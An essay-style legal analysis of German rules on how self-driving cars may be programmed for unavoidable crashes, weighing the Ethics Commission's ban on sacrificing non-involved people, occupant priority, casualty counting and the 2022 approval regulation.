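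The 2021 Act neither forbids offsetting nor requires cars to save the greater number, although a manufacturer could cite the general duty to design the system to reduce harm. The European rules of August 2022 on approving fully automated vehicles require the driving system to "minimise risks" to its occupants and other road users. Kirchmair notes that whether this includes steering towards a smaller group to save a larger one depends on interpretation.

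## Passengers, other road users and people who are not involved

Under the last sentence of Rule 9, people who help to create the risks of traffic "must not sacrifice non-involved parties", however many people are at risk. The Commission does not define "non-involved". The German word is *Unbeteiligte*, people who take no part, which the government also used when it summarised the rules in a 2017 paper for the Bundestag. The ban is aimed mainly at the driver in a conventional car, but with a self-driving car it must also bind manufacturers and operators, because accountability passes to them under Rule 10.

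Section 1.7 of the report is about the people inside the car. The Commission argues that a duty to give up one's life for others would be incompatible with the dignity of a driver or user, whose role is "established in advance". It concludes that protecting oneself is "not per se subordinate" to protecting innocent people, but repeats the ban on sacrificing those who are not involved.

The remark about roles matters because the ex ante argument for minimising casualties depends on nobody knowing in advance who will be hit. But a passenger knows she will be inside the car, so a program that always sacrificed the occupants would burden a group that anyone can identify beforehand.

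### The car on the hillside road

These principles conflict in the Commission's hillside example, where children are playing ahead of the car and there is a cliff beside the road. The Commission does not say what the car should do. If the children are not involved, the car must not sacrifice them, so it has to go over the cliff. But that would sacrifice the passenger, which section 1.7 rules out.

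Counting casualties does not settle the case either, because the result depends on how likely the children are to die. The Commission describes a choice between the driver's certain death and a risk of death for the children. Suppose there are three children, and each has a 30% chance of dying if the car brakes and stays on the road. Staying then leads to 0.9 expected deaths and going over the cliff leads to 1, so a program that minimised expected deaths would stay. If each child's risk is 40%, staying leads to 1.2 expected deaths, and the same program would go over the cliff and kill the passenger.

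One could read section 1.7 as a ranking in which passengers rank equally with other road users but below people who are not involved in traffic. The word "nevertheless", with which the Commission introduces the ban there, supports this reading. On this reading, the car would have to go over the cliff if the children counted as non-involved, but not if they counted as road users. But the Commission bases its argument on the passenger's dignity, which cannot depend on who is standing in the road.

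The conflict also depends on what "sacrifice" means. Von Ungern-Sternberg imagines a lorry that has left its lane and is about to hit a self-driving car head-on. The occupant will die unless the car swerves to the roadside, where it would kill a passer-by. Swerving would plainly sacrifice the passer-by, because it would shift the danger to someone who was safe. In the hillside case, the children are in danger, and the passenger is safe until the car turns towards the cliff. If sacrificing someone always means redirecting a danger towards them, the car may brake, stay on the road and kill the children without sacrificing them.

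That result is hard to accept, because the danger comes from the car. Under the principle of defensive necessity, German law allows more harm to a person who is the source of a danger than to an outsider. Mitsch quotes Armin Engländer's view that a manufacturer must not program a car to save its user at the cost of another road user's life, unless that person caused the danger. In the hillside case, the children did not make the car dangerous, but the person who chose to travel in it arguably did. This argument is stronger against a driver who took the bend too fast than against a passenger who ordered a taxi.

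### What involvement could mean

Involvement could mean causing the danger, benefiting from motor transport or being in the roadway. The table applies these meanings to five people. "Caused" means that the person caused this particular danger, and "benefits" means that the person is using motor transport at the time.

| Person | Caused the danger | Benefits from motor travel | Is in the roadway |
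|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian on the pavement | Not involved | Not involved | Not involved |
| Pedestrian crossing against a red light | Involved | Not involved | Involved |
| Cyclist riding correctly on the road | Not involved | Not involved | Involved |
| Occupant of another car | Involved only if the person contributed, for example by driving badly | Involved | Involved |
| Child in a driverless taxi | Not involved | Involved | Involved |

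Only the pedestrian on the pavement is in the same position whichever meaning one chooses.

Defining involvement as causing the danger fits the wording of Rule 9 best, because the Commission contrasts the non-involved with people who generate risks. This definition also gives a reason for treating the pedestrian at the red light differently. Von Ungern-Sternberg considers it legitimate to let a crash fall on the person who broke the rules, which would also encourage people to obey them. But she doubts that a car could reliably recognise violations and attribute them to the right person. Thomas Weigend, whom Mitsch quotes, notes that someone in the car's path may be drunk, may have suffered sudden heart failure or may be a police officer on duty, and that the sensors will hardly be able to distinguish these cases.

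Under Rule 9, the pedestrian at the red light would in any case lose only the special protection for people who are not involved. The general ban on offsetting victims against one another would still apply to her, so her mistake alone would not entitle a manufacturer to program the car to steer into her.

"Mobility risks" could also mean the risks of traffic in general. Everyone who uses the road would then help to create them, including a cyclist who has done nothing wrong. But a cyclist endangers others far less than a car does, and in Rule 5 the Commission wants cars to pose "as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users". It would therefore be odd to put cyclists and car occupants in the same category in a crash.

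If being involved means benefiting from road transport, who is involved depends on how direct the benefit must be. The Commission calls road transport "part of the lifeblood of modern societies", and even a pedestrian eats food that came by lorry. If indirect benefits count, everybody is involved and the ban protects no one. In the table, only a person's own use of motor transport counts, so the ban protects the cyclist but not the child in the taxi.

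The child in the taxi is the hardest case. She did not order the taxi and cannot be responsible for the danger. If being involved means causing the danger, she has the same protection as the pedestrian on the pavement, and the ban does not settle which of them may be harmed. But section 1.7 refers to any "driver or user" of a vehicle, which suggests that the Commission would count her as involved because of her role. In the lorry example, her taxi would then have to stay in its lane and she would die, even if the passer-by at the roadside were an adult who had often used such taxis.

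Being in the roadway is the easiest criterion to program, since a car needs only its sensors and a map to apply it. But it treats a child who has run after a ball the same as a reckless driver. A pedestrian on a zebra crossing would lose the special protection despite having priority over the car. A cyclist would also lose it wherever the city has not built a separate path.

### Four people on the road and one on the pavement

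The ban conflicts with programming a car to minimise deaths in von Ungern-Sternberg's case of four pedestrians crossing the road and one on the pavement. Minimising deaths would mean swerving and killing the one person. The ban rules this out because the pedestrian on the pavement is not involved in any sense, so a car that obeys it stays on the road and kills four.

Under Rule 9, programming to reduce injuries "may be justifiable", but those who create the risks "must not" sacrifice people who are not involved. This wording favours the ban. If both statements hold, a program may at most compare numbers of casualties among people who are involved. It might choose between four people in one lane and one in the next, but it could not drive into people on the pavement, however many others that would save.

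This solution depends on the four being involved. Suppose they are crossing on a green light and the car's brakes have failed. They did no more to cause the danger than the person on the pavement, and differ from that person only in being on the roadway. If involvement means causing the danger, the car will kill non-involved people on either course, and the ban doesn't settle which one it should take.

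In *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* (2018), the philosophers Dietmar Hübner and Lucie White give central importance to whether a person is involved in the impending crash. They criticise attempts to justify a rule of harm minimisation by what self-interested people would choose if they did not know their place in a future accident, because such a rule ignores this distinction. They suggest that the distinction could rest on the right not to be harmed being stronger than the right to be rescued, or on people having different claims in the situation. They would keep harm minimisation but add constraints to protect people who are not involved.

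Hübner and White consider who is involved in the crash that is about to happen, not who is involved in traffic generally. The four people in front of the car would therefore be involved even if the light was green. This makes the pavement case easier, but one has to know where the car would go without a decision to swerve. Software steers a self-driving car at every moment, so someone has to define its normal course.

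Von Ungern-Sternberg's proposal of fixed zones of risk would provide such a definition. Parliament could require self-driving cars in a dilemma to stay on their carriageway, or at least not to leave the street. She compares this to a train confined to its rails. People could then better predict where accidents would happen, and they would know that no self-driving car would swerve into them on the pavement. She thinks the constitution permits such zones but does not require them, so parliament can choose. She takes the same view of counting casualties.

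Zones remove the need to judge who is to blame for the danger, but ignoring blame can also make the outcome harsh. In an example from Mitsch, an unconscious man lies on the road, and the car can avoid him only by killing pedestrians on the left or the right. If those pedestrians are on the pavement, a car confined to the carriageway will run him over, whether he drank too much or had a heart attack. Zones also give little protection to people on a village street without a pavement.

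It is unknown how Hörnle and Wohlers would program a car for the pavement case, or whether they give bystanders special protection against software. Von Ungern-Sternberg reports that they would excuse a human driver who swerves onto the pavement, so they do not treat a victim's status as an outsider as decisive when they assess blame. But an excused killing is still unlawful, so it does not follow that a manufacturer may program a car to do the same.

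Hörnle's essays suggest different answers. The person on the pavement could claim that nobody may demand her life, like the workers on the siding in Hörnle's essay on the hijacked plane. But Hörnle later argues that programmers have no passive option, which removes one of the usual reasons for protecting a person who is safe until the car turns. Someone who accepts this argument and still wants to keep cars off the pavement needs another reason, such as involvement or predictable zones. If involvement means causing the danger, it would be an awkward reason for Hörnle and Wohlers to give, since Mitsch cites them for the view that a computer cannot assess responsibility.

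### Whether a car may favour its occupants

Manufacturers have a commercial reason to protect their customers first. Von Ungern-Sternberg cites a 2016 article in *Science* by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, whose respondents approved of altruistic cars in general but preferred to buy one that would protect its occupants. Some lawyers consider cars that protect their occupants first lawful, arguing that the law must let people choose their own survival rather than force them to sacrifice themselves. Von Ungern-Sternberg also mentions a utilitarian argument that users of self-driving cars could receive preferential treatment as a reward, because these cars make traffic safer for everyone.

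Von Ungern-Sternberg rejects priority for occupants when the choice is between one life and another. German law may excuse a person who kills to save herself, but the passenger of a self-driving car makes no such decision. The passenger has handed over the driving and, like someone on a train or plane, has no influence on an accident. Von Ungern-Sternberg adds that neither public acceptance nor a reward for using safer technology can outweigh everyone's equal right to life.

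Acceptance is the more serious of these two considerations. If many people refused to use cars that might sacrifice them, human drivers would go on causing accidents that software could have prevented. The number who would refuse is uncertain, because a survey about an imaginary purchase is weak evidence of what people will do. If the same rule bound all manufacturers, buyers could not switch to a model that gave occupants more priority, though they could keep driving themselves. People's preferences also depend on whether they imagine themselves as occupants or passers-by, since participants in the experiments in *Autonome Fahrzeuge und moralische Dilemmas*, a dissertation from Düsseldorf, tended to protect their own lives in either position. If that wish justified priority for occupants, it would equally justify priority for passers-by.

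Wörner reaches the same conclusion as von Ungern-Sternberg through criminal law. She uses Jan Joerden's variation on Welzel's case, in which a wagon carrying five people is rolling towards a munitions train. An official could divert the wagon, but it would then kill five track workers. He must not divert it, although the people in the wagon will die. Wörner compares the wagon to a self-driving car and infers that the car's program may not save the occupants by killing people who were safe. In her view, anyone who chooses such a car agrees to this. But the child in the taxi did not choose the car, so the argument has to rest on the rights of the people outside it.

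It is also unknown whether Hörnle and Wohlers allow a car to favour its occupants. Their leniency towards human drivers does not settle this, because it concerns blame after an accident.

Favouring occupants could matter more often in non-fatal accidents. Von Ungern-Sternberg points out that a program might always put the occupants' health before other people's, or accept greater total damage to keep the insurer's bill low. If it steered towards cheaper cars to do so, poorer owners would suffer more of the crashes. She thinks regulation is needed because manufacturers, insurers, owners and users all have an interest in programs that favour the occupants or the insurer.

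### The regulation of 2022

Germany dealt with the deadly cases in the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), which sets out the detailed requirements for vehicles under the Autonomous Driving Act and came into force on 1 July 2022. Under Annex 1, if a car can avoid a collision that threatens its occupants' lives only by endangering the lives of other road users or uninvolved third parties, the protection of those people must not rank below (*nicht nachrangig*) the protection of the occupants. Some call this the "Mercedes rule", because a Mercedes representative had announced that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants first.

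A statute of 12 May 2026 amended the regulation, but this provision still has its original wording. The Federal Motor Transport Authority may approve a vehicle only if it meets the annex's requirements, but it can grant exceptions for testing and development.

A manufacturer therefore may not program a car to swerve into a passer-by on the ground that the occupant's life ranks higher. But "not below" permits both equal rank and a program that puts the people outside first. A car that went over the cliff to save the children would not violate this provision, whatever the Commission wrote about sacrificing oneself. A manufacturer that ranks everyone equally still has to decide what the car does when it can save either one occupant or one pedestrian. The annex also requires the "highest priority" for the safety of all road users, uninvolved third parties and occupants, but this does not determine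 whom the car should protect when it cannot protect them all.

Under the ministry's regulation, a car must avoid hitting people if it can do so by emergency braking or by a swerve that endangers nobody else, inside or outside the car. This provision therefore does not require the car to drive onto the pavement to save four people, or over the cliff to save the children, though it does not expressly forbid either manoeuvre. Section 3(8) also requires the car to weigh the risks to everyone affected, and a manufacturer could cite this in favour of counting casualties. Braking and staying on the road still looks legally safer.

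The regulation lists "uninvolved third parties" separately from other road users, but its opening section on scope and definitions does not define the term. German traffic rules also apply to pedestrians, so even someone on the pavement may count as a road user. The classification makes no difference in crashes that threaten the occupants, because the regulation gives both groups the same protection. It contains no equivalent of the special ban in Rule 9.
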